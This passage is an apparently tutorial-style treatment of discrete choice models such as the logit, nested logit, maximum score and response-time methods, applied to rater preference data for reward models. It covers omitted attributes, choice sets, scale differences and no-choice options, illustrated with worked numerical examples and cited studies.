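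Unrecorded attributes cause the same bias, but the standard errors don't reveal it. Suppose raters like replies that cite sources, with a weight of +0.3 per source, and that in the available replies every extra hundred words comes with one extra source. If the analyst records only errors and length, her estimated weight on length will approach −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 per hundred words. She will conclude that one error is worth 1,000 words instead of 250, and more answers will make her more confident. Her predictions will be accurate while sources and length move together, but they will fail for a reply padded without extra sources. Experimenters can avoid this bias by varying length independently of everything else that raters care about. An unrecorded attribute that is unrelated to the recorded ones does less damage because it becomes part of the error term.

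Analysts of real choices also have to guess which options each person had. A wrong guess can badly distort the estimated weights. Suppose a car and a bus cost the same, and commuters place a weight of −0.1 on each minute of travel time and have no other systematic preference between the two. Half the commuters have no bus service, but the analyst assumes that everyone can take the bus.

| | Choose the bus, among those with a service | Choose the bus, among all commuters |
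|---|---|---|
| Bus and car equally fast | 50% | 25% |
| Bus 20 minutes faster | 88% | 44% |

A logit fitted to the right-hand column gives a weight of −0.043 per minute, less than half the true size. It also gives the bus a constant of −1.10, as if commuters disliked buses. Both estimates are wrong because the analyst treated commuters who had no bus available as if they had chosen not to take one.

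One response is to assume less about the choice sets. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) assumes only that each person had at least some known number of alternatives, greater than one. The parameters are then only partially identified, meaning that the choices narrow them down to a range of values instead of a single one. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) uses variables that change what is available without changing what people want. Even with such variables, further assumptions may be needed to tell whether two products are substitutes if they never appear in the same choice set.

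School applications raise a related difficulty, because families may leave out schools they like. Before a 2004 redesign, applicants to New York City's public high schools could list only five of more than 600 programmes (Che, Grenet and He, 2025, *Allocating Students to Schools*). An analyst who reads each list as a family's five favourites assumes that nobody left out a popular programme because the chance of admission was small. Che and colleagues also review methods that start from the final assignment. If the assignment is stable, no student would rather attend a school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. The analyst can then treat the schools that would have admitted a student as that student's choice set, and the assigned school as the student's favourite among them.

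## What rests on the assumed noise, and what happens when noise is unequal

To solve for the weights, the analyst needs the curve that turns utility differences into choice probabilities. She sets that curve by choosing an error distribution, and she usually also assumes that the errors have the same spread for every person and question. Much of what she concludes about the strength of preferences depends on these two assumptions.

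### How noise reveals the strength of a preference

If raters chose without noise, they would all choose B over A because V(B) is higher by 0.2, and they would do the same if it were higher by 20. We could learn only the order of the replies from such choices. Cubing every score would preserve that order, so we couldn't tell from the choices whether one gap between scores is larger than another.

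An ordering can still reveal trade-offs between attributes. Suppose raters always choose an error-free reply over a reply with one error when the error-free reply is 240 words longer, but never when it is 260 words longer. Then the most extra words they will accept to avoid one error is between 240 and 260.

When choices are noisy, how often raters choose the better reply depends on the gap in reward between the two replies. In the logit model, 55% of raters choose the better reply when the gap is 0.2, and 73% do when it is 1.0. But the analyst has to assume an error distribution to infer gaps from percentages. That assumption determines, for example, how much stronger a preference is when 99% of raters choose the better reply than when 73% do.

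| Assumed distribution of the error difference | Gap behind 73% | Gap behind 99% | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (the logit) | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Normal with variance 1 (the probit) | 0.62 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Cauchy, which has much heavier tails | 0.89 | 32 | 36 |

All three distributions fit both percentages exactly. Other pairs can help rule some out, because the gap between A and D must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and D. This check works only if the noise has the same distribution in every comparison.

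If the noise can differ from pair to pair, even the direction of a preference becomes uncertain. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) define a preference as a higher average utility. They prove that if the analyst assumes little more about the noise than that it averages zero, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options, a result they describe as well known to specialists. Even if B is chosen more often, A may have the higher average utility, because the choices of B may reflect small differences in utility and the choices of A large ones.

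In their example, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The utility of an amount x is x to the power a, where a varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. The person takes the certain payment whenever a is below 1, which happens 60% of the time. But the gamble's average utility is 0.05 higher, because its advantage is large when a is high. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the certain payment has the higher average utility.

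But that example depends on the convention of giving the amount 1 a utility of 1 on every occasion. If we instead give the amount 20 a utility of 1 on every occasion, no choice changes, but the certain payment has the higher average utility, again by about 0.05. Choices therefore don't determine a common unit for averaging utilities across occasions.

### What majorities reveal

In 1975, Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator, which does not require the analyst to specify a noise distribution. For each candidate set of weights, the analyst counts how often the rater chose the reply with the higher V, then keeps the weights with the highest count.

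For comparisons of two replies, the main condition is that the difference between the error terms has a median of zero, whatever the attributes of the replies. A majority of raters then chooses B exactly when V(B) is higher than V(A). The noise can otherwise have any shape, and its spread can vary between raters and between questions. In the table, raters compare an error-free reply with a shorter reply that has one error.

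| Extra length of the error-free reply | Share choosing it, standard noise | Share choosing it, twice the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 55% | 52.5% |
| 250 words | 50% | 50% |
| 300 words | 45% | 47.5% |

The majority switches at 250 words in both columns, so maximum score finds the same trade-off in both groups.

The questions must also meet the rank condition, and at least one attribute that raters care about must vary continuously over a wide range. If all length differences were multiples of 100 words, the majorities would show only that one error is worth between 200 and 300 words. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the count, so the analyst still has to fix the scale by convention.

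Maximum score doesn't estimate choice probabilities, so the analyst can predict that most raters will choose B but not whether 55% or 95% will. The typical error in its estimates shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, rather than the square root as with the logit, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers instead of four. It also doesn't remove the bias from an unrecorded attribute that varies with length, such as the number of sources, because the median error then depends on length.

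### Using response times

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Instead of assuming a shape for the noise, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that response time falls as the utility gap, including random error, grows. The analyst does not need to know how quickly it falls, but equal gaps must always produce equal response times. Response times then provide a common unit for measuring utility gaps, which choices alone do not.

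If the raters who choose A do so by wide margins, their answers should be fast. A majority for B therefore reveals a preference for B as long as the choices of A are not too fast. Let p be the share choosing B, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A-choosers and B-choosers who have answered by time t. The condition is

F_A(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_B(t) for every t

This means B must never trail A in the number of answers so far. Suppose 550 of 1,000 raters eventually choose B, but after ten seconds 120 have chosen A and 100 have chosen B. The condition fails, so we can't tell from the final majority which reply has the higher average utility.

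The proof relies on the fact that an answer arrives by time t exactly when the utility gap behind it exceeds a threshold, which falls as t increases. If B never trails, then gaps above any given size favour B at least as often as they favour A, so the average gap can't favour A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that this condition holds whenever the data come from a model of this kind with symmetric noise, including the logit and the probit, so an analyst who believes in the logit should expect the condition to hold when checked.

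If the analyst assumes symmetric noise, response times can also rank two options that a person has never compared, provided the person has repeatedly compared each with the same reference option. Suppose someone prefers both X and Y to the reference. For each, the analyst finds the response time by which the person had chosen it in half of all repetitions. The option with the shorter time has the higher utility.

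Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested this method on two existing datasets of choices between lotteries. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices, and in the other, 30 people each made 200. They used choices involving a reference lottery to predict choices between the other lotteries. The method predicted 76% correctly in the first dataset and 72% in the second, compared with 60% and 59% for the best of four standard models. In the original researchers' test, on choices between snacks, the method had predicted 81% correctly.

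This advantage may not come from the noise assumptions alone, because the standard models also used utility functions with a single parameter for each person's attitude to risk, whereas the response-time method could rank the lotteries in any order. The advantage disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani made the stronger assumption that noise has the same distribution in every pair, which let them predict choice frequencies. The response-time method's average error was then 21 percentage points in the first dataset and 26 in the second, compared with 14 and 19 for the best standard model in each. The best standard model differed between the datasets, and the difference in error in the second dataset was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

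### Response times in reward modelling

In the lottery experiments, people answered the same question many times, but developers of reward models often collect just one answer per comparison. *ResponseRank* (December 2025) offers a method for such data. Raters read at different speeds and long replies take longer to judge, so the method compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater with texts of similar length. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps.

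The training objective treats each ranking as a series of logit choices. The first choice is the strongest preference in the whole group, the next is the strongest of the rest, and so on. A dummy entry with a score gap of zero is ranked last, which trains the model to score each chosen reply above the rejected one. When a group contains a single comparison, the objective reduces to the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood.

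In simulations with informative response times, the method performed as well as a Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. The real data came from MultiPref, which has four judgements on each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies. The researchers trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgement per pair and scored them on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models. They tried several signals of preference strength and averaged the results over 30 runs.

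| Signal used to rank the comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among the four judgements | 55.6% |
| The rater's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did worse than using no ranking. One likely reason is that the recorded time also included the work of labeling and justifying preferences. The result is therefore weak evidence about response times in simpler tasks.

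Only agreement produced a clear gain, but that model used information from all four judgements, while the Bradley-Terry model used one, so part of the gain may come from the extra judgements. Agreement is also a rough measure of choice frequency, which the logit already relies on as evidence of utility gaps. A pair on which all four raters agree probably has a larger gap than one on which they split three to one.

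### Groups with unequal noise

Now suppose a second group of raters has the same weights as the first but works in a hurry, so the noise in its choices has twice the spread. These raters choose A with probability 0.475 instead of 0.45. Choices identify only the weights divided by the spread of the noise, so a standard logit model fitted to enough varied questions will give weights of −0.5 per error and −0.2 per hundred words, half the true values. One error is still worth 250 words, but an analyst who compares the two groups' weights directly will wrongly conclude that hurried raters mind errors only half as much.

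Pooling the groups can also distort the trade-off between errors and length. Suppose half the questions compare replies that differ only by one error, and the other half compare replies that differ only by 300 words. If both groups answer both kinds of question in equal numbers, the pooled weights are about −0.74 for errors and −0.29 for length, and one error is still worth about 250 words. If the hurried raters answer only the questions about errors and the others answer only those about length, the pooled weights are −0.5 and −0.4, and one error appears to be worth 125 words. The same distortion occurs within a single group if its raters are noisier when checking for errors than when judging length.

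### The Swait-Louviere test

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test of whether two groups have the same weights, allowing for unequal noise. We can apply it to invented results from three groups of 1,000 raters. In each group, 500 raters compare replies that differ only by one error, and the other 500 compare replies that differ only by 300 words.

| Group | Choose the error-free reply | Choose the shorter reply | Weight per error | Weight per hundred words |
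|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 366 of 500 | 384 of 500 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Hurried | 311 of 500 | 323 of 500 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Tolerant of errors | 311 of 500 | 384 of 500 | −0.50 | −0.40 |

To compare the careful and hurried groups, the analyst takes four steps:

1. She fits a separate logit to each group and adds the two log-likelihoods, which gives −1,218.0.
2. She fits one logit to both groups with common weights, but multiplies all the weights by an unknown positive factor for the hurried group. The best-fitting factor is 0.50, and the log-likelihood is again −1,218.0.
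3. She doubles the fall in log-likelihood between the first two steps and compares it with a chi-squared distribution. With K weights, the separate models have 2K parameters and the joint model has K + 1, so there are K − 1 degrees of freedom. Here K is 2, and the threshold at the 5% level is 3.84. The statistic is almost zero, so she does not reject common weights.
4. She fixes the factor at 1 and fits the joint model again. The log-likelihood falls to −1,233.9, and twice the fall is 31.9. The threshold is again 3.84, because this step removes one parameter. She rejects equal noise.

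For the careful and tolerant groups, the statistic in the third step is 9.4, so she rejects common weights and stops. Without common weights, she has no basis for comparing the noise in the two groups.

The test shows less than is usually claimed. Passing the third step means the two groups' weights could be proportional, but it doesn't show that they are equal. The hurried raters' choices would look the same if they had ordinary noise and cared half as much about both errors and length. Failing the step doesn't prove the weights differ, because a group with the careful raters' weights, but twice the noise whenever it had to check for errors, would be expected to make the same choices as the tolerant group.

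### When the scale differs from person to person

The same ambiguity led to a dispute over models in which every person has their own scale. Analysts often use a mixed logit, in which the weights vary from person to person according to some distribution, usually the normal. Louviere and others argued that much of this variation is really variation in scale, with some people simply choosing more randomly than others. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, built a model that allows for both. Person n's weights are

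s(n) × β + [γ + (1 − γ) × s(n)] × η(n)

Here β is the list of average weights, and s(n) is the person's scale, a positive number drawn from a lognormal distribution with mean 1. The person's departures from the average weights, η(n), follow a normal distribution. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the scale also multiplies these departures. If s(n) is 1 for everyone, the model becomes the usual mixed logit. If every η(n) is zero, people differ only in scale.

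Fiebig and colleagues fitted these models to ten choice experiments on medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The generalised model scored best in seven datasets, and the model with only scale differences scored best in the other three. In 68 of 80 simulated cases, the criterion correctly identified whether scale varied.

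One of the pizza experiments shows why the generalised model fit better. Of 328 people, 24 always chose the pizza with fresher ingredients and 27 always chose the cheaper one, while others seemed to choose almost at random. A normal distribution of weights has trouble producing both extremes. The generalised model predicted that if one of two identical services switched to fresh ingredients and charged $4 more, 8% of people would almost certainly choose it and 5% would almost certainly avoid it. The mixed logit put almost nobody in either group.

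Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that these models can't measure differences in scale separately from differences in weights, though they do not dispute that people may differ in scale. In a logit with linear utility, a person's scale and weights affect choices only through their product. Any combination of varying scales and varying weights therefore gives exactly the same choice probabilities as some distribution of weights alone, with the scale fixed at 1. If each person's scale multiplies all of their weights, the weights in that distribution are generally correlated, since people with a large weight on time will tend to have a large weight on cost.

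This is easy to see with lognormal weights, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Suppose the logarithms of the weights on time and cost have variances of 2 and 3 and a covariance of 1. This could result from independent weights, whose logarithms have variances of 1 and 2, multiplied by a scale whose logarithm has a variance of 1. It could equally result from a constant scale in a population where people who mind delays also tend to mind costs, and no choice data could distinguish the two explanations.

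Hess and Rose illustrate the point with 17,020 choices between routes by 2,197 people in Denmark. With correlated normal weights, adding a random scale raised the log-likelihood from −9,654 to −9,347. Correlated lognormal weights without a random scale reached −9,326.7, with one parameter fewer. Independent lognormal weights with a random scale reached −9,326.5, which is the same apart from simulation error, as expected from the algebra. Changing the distribution of the weights therefore improved the fit more than adding a random scale to normal weights did, so the gain from adding the random scale is not strong evidence that scale varies.

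The better fit in the ten datasets still shows that a normal distribution describes people's weights poorly, because too many people have very large weights or weights close to zero on every attribute. A model that captures this pattern can predict choices better, whatever causes it. Fiebig and colleagues point out that a varying scale is one way of specifying how weights vary, so the two sides agree on the algebra. But the fit can't show whether people with small weights choose more randomly or care less about every attribute. In *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* (2017), Hess and Kenneth Train concluded that a mixed logit with fully correlated weights already allows for differences in scale, and that a model which attributes all correlation to scale will also count correlation from other sources as scale. A reward model that learns a separate noise level for each prompt has a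 similar ambiguity.

To separate noise from weights, an analyst needs information beyond the choices or an assumption about what affects the noise. Hess and Rose suggest relating scale to measured features of the person or the task, or estimating it jointly with other measurements. An experimenter could randomly assign raters to work with or without a time limit. If she assumes the limit affects only how carefully they choose, she can attribute a proportional fall in all the estimated weights to noise. If the limit also makes raters less patient with long replies, the ratio of the weights will change, and the third step of the Swait-Louviere test can detect the change.

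## What a no-choice option adds to the model

In every question so far, raters have had to choose one of the two replies, even if they found both useless. The analyst can let them reject both by adding a third alternative, "neither". Researchers call this a no-choice option, an opt-out, an outside option or "none of the above".

### A zero point for utility

In the logit, "neither" is another alternative with its own systematic utility. The table gives the choice probabilities for two values of that utility, with the replies' utilities unchanged at V(A) = −2.0 and V(B) = −1.8.

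| | A | B | Neither | A in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(neither) = −2.5 | 0.354 | 0.432 | 0.214 | 0.45 |
| V(neither) = −1.0 | 0.202 | 0.247 | 0.550 | 0.45 |

79% of raters accept one of the replies in the first row, and 45% do in the second. A forced choice gives the same result in both cases.

Because the sum in the softmax cancels for any two alternatives, a reply i and "neither" satisfy

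log [P(i) / P(neither)] = V(i) − V(neither)

The log-odds of choosing each reply over "neither" are therefore 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B in the first row, and −1.0 and −0.8 in the second. The forced choice showed only that A's utility is 0.2 below B's, but the new question also shows how far each reply is above or below "neither". If the analyst sets V(neither) to zero, a reply has positive utility if more than half of raters would accept it when it is the only reply on offer.

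When replies are described by attributes, this zero point becomes a standard that a reply has to meet. If V(neither) is −2.5, an error-free reply breaks even at 625 words, because −0.4 × 6.25 = −2.5, and a reply with one error breaks even at 375 words. If V(neither) is −1.0, an error-free reply breaks even at 250 words, and most raters would reject any reply with an error, however short. These lengths are ratios of utilities, so they don't depend on the convention for level or scale.

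The absolute utility of rejection remains unknown, since the overall level of the three utilities is still arbitrary. Raters who reject both replies may be content to go without an answer or badly in need of one. For the same reason, a change in the rejection rate has two possible explanations. The probabilities would move from the first row of the table to the second if the utility of "neither" rose by 1.5, perhaps because raters found a good search engine, or if the utilities of both replies fell by 1.5.

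The scale still depends on the assumed errors. If raters in the first row hurried and their errors had twice the spread, the log-odds would halve to 0.25 and 0.35, and the share rejecting both replies would rise from 21% to 27%, even though the raters' systematic utilities had not changed. An analyst who compares rejection rates between groups can therefore mistake a difference in noise for a difference in preference, just as one who compares weights can.

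### Comparing alternatives from different questions

Because "neither" can appear in every question, it can link alternatives that people never compare directly. If the log-odds of choosing A over "neither" are 0.5 in one question, and the log-odds of choosing a reply D over "neither" are 0.2 in another, then A's utility is 0.3 higher than D's, assuming "neither" has the same utility in both questions.

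The same link can identify weights that forced choices miss. Suppose one question offers two 200-word replies and the next offers two 800-word replies. Forced choices can't identify the weight on length here, because the replies in each question are equally long. If all four replies are free of errors and V(neither) is −2.5, the model predicts that 8% of raters reject the short pair and 50% reject the long pair. The analyst can infer the weight on length from that difference.

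Much of the experience with such questions comes from conjoint choice experiments, which Haaijer and Wedel (2007) review for marketing researchers in *Conjoint Choice Experiments*. Respondents repeatedly choose between invented products, each described by a list of attributes. Experimenters often add the same base alternative to every choice set to compare utilities across sets. This alternative may be a particular product or a no-choice option.

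Haaijer and Wedel note a disadvantage of the no-choice option, which is that people who choose it provide no information about the products and their attributes. This is true when a single question is repeated. If 55% of raters choose "neither", only the other 45% help the analyst estimate V(A) − V(B), so she needs 2.2 times as many answers to reach the precision of a forced choice. But when the questions vary, as with the short and long pairs, the rejections are informative too.

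*D-optimal conjoint choice designs with no-choice options for a nested logit model* (Goos, Vermeulen and Vandebroek, 2010) derives a formula for the information in such experiments and uses it to measure the loss. *Models and optimal designs for conjoint choice experiments including a no-choice option* (Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek, 2008) compares designs that allow for the no-choice option with one that ignores it. Allowing for it improved estimates and predictions only marginally, as long as the analyst fitted the model that had generated the data, so designers may not need to change their questions much in response to the loss.

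### Coding the no-choice option

That condition matters because analysts disagree about which model is right. Vermeulen and colleagues count three models in the literature, two of them versions of the ordinary logit and the third a nested logit.

"Neither" is difficult to handle in the ordinary logit because it has no attributes. Analysts often enter it as a row of zeros, which makes its systematic utility zero in every question. But if they enter errors and length as plain numbers, a row of zeros also describes an error-free reply of no words.

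The zeros have different meanings under other codings. With indicator coding, the analyst enters 0 for the first level of an attribute and 1 for the second, so zeros describe a reply with the first level of every attribute. With effects coding, which is common in conjoint experiments, the analyst enters −1 and +1, so zeros describe a reply halfway between the levels. Haaijer and Wedel warn that under effects coding the zeros act as real levels and can bias the estimates.

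A hypothetical experiment shows how large the bias can be. Raters choose among four replies and "neither". Each reply has zero or one error and is 200 or 500 words long. The true weights are −1.0 per error and −0.4 per 100 words, and V(neither) is −1.0, so 32% of raters choose "neither". The table shows what a logit model would estimate from unlimited answers.

| Model | Reply that "neither" is equated with | Weight per error | Weight per hundred words | Words that offset one error | Predicted rejections |
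|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, plain numbers | No errors, no words | −0.82 | −0.20 | 414 | 40% |
| Zeros, indicator coding | No errors, 200 words | −0.93 | −0.38 | 246 | 35% |
| Zeros, effects coding | Half an error, 350 words | −0.80 | −0.32 | 253 | 17% |
| Any coding, with a constant | None | −1.0 | −0.4 | 250 | 32% |

In the first three rows, the utility of rejection is fixed in advance, so the model can only get closer to the observed rejection rate by distorting the weights. Using plain numbers badly distorts the trade-off between errors and length. Effects coding leaves the trade-off almost intact in this balanced design, but it shrinks both weights by a fifth and predicts about half the true number of rejections.

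The analyst can fix this by giving "neither" its own constant and estimating it along with the weights. The coding of the attributes then no longer affects the predictions, because the constant adjusts for whatever levels the zeros represent. Haaijer and Wedel point out an equivalent solution with the same number of parameters. Instead of adding a constant, the analyst can include an indicator for every brand, with none left out as the baseline. Each indicator then measures its brand against the no-choice option.

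The constant is harder to interpret than the weights. Campbell and Erdem (2018) write in *Including opt-out options in discrete choice experiments* that it captures the average effect of everything outside the attributes that leads people to opt out, such as a bias towards the status quo or the difficulty of the question. It equals the utility of going without only if those other influences are absent.

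### Nesting the offered alternatives

A constant for "neither" lets the model match the average rate of rejection, but the logit still assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. When B improves, the logit predicts that it takes raters from A and from "neither" in proportion to their shares. That may be wrong if the replies have something unobserved in common. A rater who dislikes chatbots will tend to reject both replies, while one who likes them will switch between A and B and rarely choose "neither". Campbell and Erdem suggest that people may also see the other alternatives as closer substitutes for each other because they often know the opt-out from experience but can only imagine the rest.

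The nested logit allows for this by putting the replies in one nest and leaving "neither" on its own. The errors of A and B then share a component. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the error is specific to each reply, and the shared part of the error variance is 1 − λ². At λ = 1 nothing is shared and the model is the ordinary logit. At λ = 0.5, three quarters of the variance is shared. The probabilities are

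P(A, given that a rater accepts a reply) = exp(V(A)/λ) / [exp(V(A)/λ) + exp(V(B)/λ)]

P(accept a reply) = exp(λI) / [exp(λI) + exp(V(neither))]

where I = log [exp(V(A)/λ) + exp(V(B)/λ)]. The term I is the logsum, and λI is the expected utility of the better reply, up to a constant.

Haaijer and Wedel describe this model as one in which people first decide whether to choose anything and then what to choose. *Nested logit* rejects that reading. The model describes a single choice among all the alternatives, and splitting the probability into two factors is only a convenient way to write it.

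As in any nested logit, choices identify only the ratio λ between the scale of the whole tree and the scale of the nest, so the analyst has to fix one of the two. The formulas above fix the scale of the whole tree. The table gives the parameters under both conventions for a model with λ = 0.5 that reproduces the original probabilities of 0.354, 0.432 and 0.214.

| Scale set to 1 | Weight per error | Weight per hundred words | V(neither) | λ |
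|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.9 | 0.5 |
| Nest of replies | −1.0 | −0.4 | −3.8 | 0.5 |

Both rows describe the same raters. The second row reproduces the weights from the forced choice, because the choice between A and B takes place within the nest. An analyst who ran a forced-choice survey and then one with a no-choice option could wrongly conclude that the option had halved the importance of every attribute if they fixed the scale of the whole tree in the second survey. *Nested logit* shows that the convention also generally changes a weight's t-ratio, and therefore its significance test, but not the ratio of two weights or that ratio's standard error.

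The ordinary logit with V(neither) = −2.5 and the nested logit with λ = 0.5 fit the original question equally well, because three probabilities that sum to one cannot determine λ, the constant, and the difference between A and B all at once. The two models' predictions differ once the replies on offer change.

| Alternatives on offer | Rejections, ordinary logit | Rejections, nested logit with λ = 0.5 |
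|---|---|---|
| A, B, neither | 21% | 21% |
| A, neither | 38% | 29% |
| A, B without its error, neither | 12% | 16% |

In the nested model, fewer raters switch to "neither" when B is removed, because more of them accept A. Likewise, when B's error is corrected, more of the raters who switch to B come from A and fewer come from "neither". To estimate λ, the analyst therefore needs questions that vary the quality or number of replies.

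In the nested model, the log-odds of A against "neither" equal the difference in their utilities only when A is the only reply offered. They are 0.9 in that question and fall to 0.5 when B is also offered. In the ordinary logit, they would be 0.5 in both, so comparing the answers to both questions tests the ordinary model.

Analysts sometimes use the nest instead of the constant. In the version that Haaijer and Wedel describe, λ is the only extra parameter, as the constant is in the ordinary logit. *The 'no-choice' alternative in conjoint choice experiments* (Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel, 2001) examines which of the two is preferable. Without a constant, λ has to account for both the overall rate of rejection and the substitution between replies, and it may be unable to do both. For example, if errors and length enter as plain numbers and V(neither) is zero, the logsum for A and B at the true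 weights is −1.2, and the model predicts that more than half of raters reject both replies for any positive λ. Including both parameters avoids this problem.

Another risk is that some software leaves out the division by λ inside the nest. According to *Nested logit*, this changes the model and not just its normalisation. The change is harmless for a plain "neither", which shares no attribute with the replies, because the analyst can rescale the weights afterwards, but it matters when the opt-out is the person's current situation. Suppose commuters choose between two new bus services and their present journey, all of which have a cost. With λ = 0.5 and a single weight on cost, the undivided model implies that a pound spent on the present journey counts twice as much as a pound spent on a bus. The analyst can correct this by placing the present journey in its own nest and constraining that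 nest's parameter to equal λ.

Campbell and Erdem tested how much the model specification matters, using simulated choices of medication with three definitions of the opt-out. They fitted a logit with a constant, a nested logit, a model in which some people consider only the opt-out or never consider it, and a combination of all three. Choosing the wrong model affected estimates of willingness to pay and forecasts of market shares. No single model was best throughout, so they recommend fitting several and weighing the support for each.

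### Forecasting demand and measuring surplus

An analyst who wants to know only how people trade one attribute against another may not need a no-choice option. Campbell and Erdem consider it necessary when the aim is to predict how many people will take up a new product or treatment, because a forced choice assumes that everyone takes one. Among the experiments that Haaijer and Wedel list, most of those with a fixed product as the base took the decision to buy as given, for instance by asking which trip people would prefer once they had decided to go on holiday. Most of the others offered "none", "other" or the product people already owned. The choice probabilities might then serve as forecasts of market shares, and the share choosing "none" as a measure of how little people want this kind of product.

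The zero point also affects estimates of how much an improvement is worth. The table shows the effect of correcting B's error under the ordinary logit, with surplus measured in words as before.

| | Forced choice | V(neither) = −2.5 | V(neither) = −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who accept a reply, before | 100% | 79% | 45% |
| Raters who accept a reply, after | 100% | 88% | 61% |
| Gain in surplus per rater | 166 words | 139 words | 89 words |

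The gain from the correction is smaller when raters can reject both replies, because those who would still reject both gain nothing from it. Applying the forced-choice figure to raters who can reject both would overstate the gain, by almost a factor of two in the last column.

A no-choice option also lets the analyst value the whole set of replies, which a forced choice cannot do. In the ordinary logit with standard errors, the surplus from having the replies on offer, compared with having only "neither", is

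−log P(neither) / α

where α is again the size of the weight on cost, or here on length. For V(neither) = −2.5 this gives 1.54 / 0.4 = 3.85 hundred words, or 385 words per rater. Correcting B's error increases it by 139 words, or 36%. Percentage changes in surplus, which had no meaning when the level of utility was arbitrary, are meaningful for surplus measured from rejection.

This total depends on the choice of model much more than the gain from a correction does. The nested logit with λ = 0.5 fits the original question equally well and has the same P(neither), but its weight on length, measured on the scale of the whole tree, is 0.2 instead of 0.4. Under this model, the two replies are therefore worth 770 words. Its estimate of the gain from correcting B's error is 135 words, close to the ordinary logit's 139. The total depends heavily on how much raters would lose if both replies disappeared.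 Both are always available in the original question, so it provides no evidence about that loss beyond what the assumed error distribution implies.

Neither figure accounts for changes in the outside option. An analyst who sets V(neither) to zero in each of two years assumes that choosing neither was equally good in both. If choosing neither became more attractive between those years, she will record a fall in surplus, even though people who were free to choose it are better off.

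### Many outside options treated as one

In studies of real markets, the analyst sees how many people bought each product she has data on and assigns everyone else to a single outside option, because choices of "neither" aren't recorded. For example, a transport planner may know from ticket sales how many commuters take the bus or the train, but not how many of the rest drive and how many walk.

In a logit, combining alternatives in this way is harmless as long as the same ones are always available, because the combined option behaves like a single alternative whose systematic utility is the logsum of its members. But if some commuters can walk or drive while others can only walk, the outside option is better for the first group. When walking and driving are equally attractive, its utility is higher for that group by log 2, or about 0.69, and a constant that is the same for everyone can't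 capture this difference.

In *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives*, Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2026) examine what this practice loses. They don't assume a logit or any other error distribution, and ask only whether some distribution of preference rankings in the population could produce the observed shares. Their main example, relabelled here as a choice of transport, includes these two situations.

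| Available | Bus | Train | Walking (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, walking | 67% | – | 33% |
| Bus, train, walking | 33% | 17% | 50% |

Adding a train raises the share who walk from 33% to 50%. No random utility model allows this, because a new alternative can't make walking the favourite of anyone who preferred the bus to it. But an analyst who combines walking and driving into one outside option discards both rows, because they include walking but not driving. In the remaining data, commuters split evenly between the bus and train when those are the only options, and two thirds choose the outside option whenever it is available. These shares perfectly fit a population in which two thirds always prefer the outside option, and both they and the remaining third are evenly divided between preferring the bus and preferring the train. The analyst would conclude that commuters maximise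 utility, although the full data rule this out.

The same holds in general. Kono and colleagues derive a complete list of inequalities that the observed shares must satisfy if a random utility model generated them. Some require that the implied number of people with a particular pattern of preferences is not negative. Others compare these numbers across choice sets that contain different unobserved alternatives. Combining the unobserved alternatives discards all but the simplest inequalities of this second kind. Because none of the inequalities follows from the rest, there are always possible datasets that violate only a discarded one.

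The discarded choice sets can also show how popular the unobserved alternatives are. Suppose instead that, in the same example, 75% of commuters take the train when the only other option is driving, 50% when it is walking, and 33% when both are available. Adding walking to train and driving then moves 42% of commuters off the train, and in a random utility model all of them must walk. By the same reasoning, adding driving to train and walking means at least 17% drive. Since the other 67% walk or drive when all three options are available, between 42% and 50% walk and between 17% and 25% drive.

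With a single outside option, the planner could say only that each share lies between zero and 67%. That range is of little use for deciding on a petrol tax, whose effect depends on how many people drive. Kono and colleagues tighten such bounds further with a linear program that uses every implication of the random utility model. In real datasets, they find that the resulting bounds are substantially narrower than those from a single outside option.

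These gains depend on knowing which unobserved alternatives each person had. If walking and driving are always available together, there are no partial choice sets, and combining the two into one outside option loses no information. If their availability varies but the analyst doesn't know how, the data restrict preferences even less than the single outside option suggests. A "none of these" option in a survey can hide the same variation. One person who rejects every holiday on offer will stay at home and another will book elsewhere, but both choose "none of these".

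## Why people choose none of the above, and what that does to the estimates

In a random utility model, a person chooses "none of these" only because she prefers rejection to the best alternative on offer. But people may also reject alternatives because they can't decide between them, are tired of answering, or object to the question. An analyst who reads all these rejections as a low opinion of what was on offer will put the zero point in the wrong place.

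### Rejection when two alternatives are hard to rank

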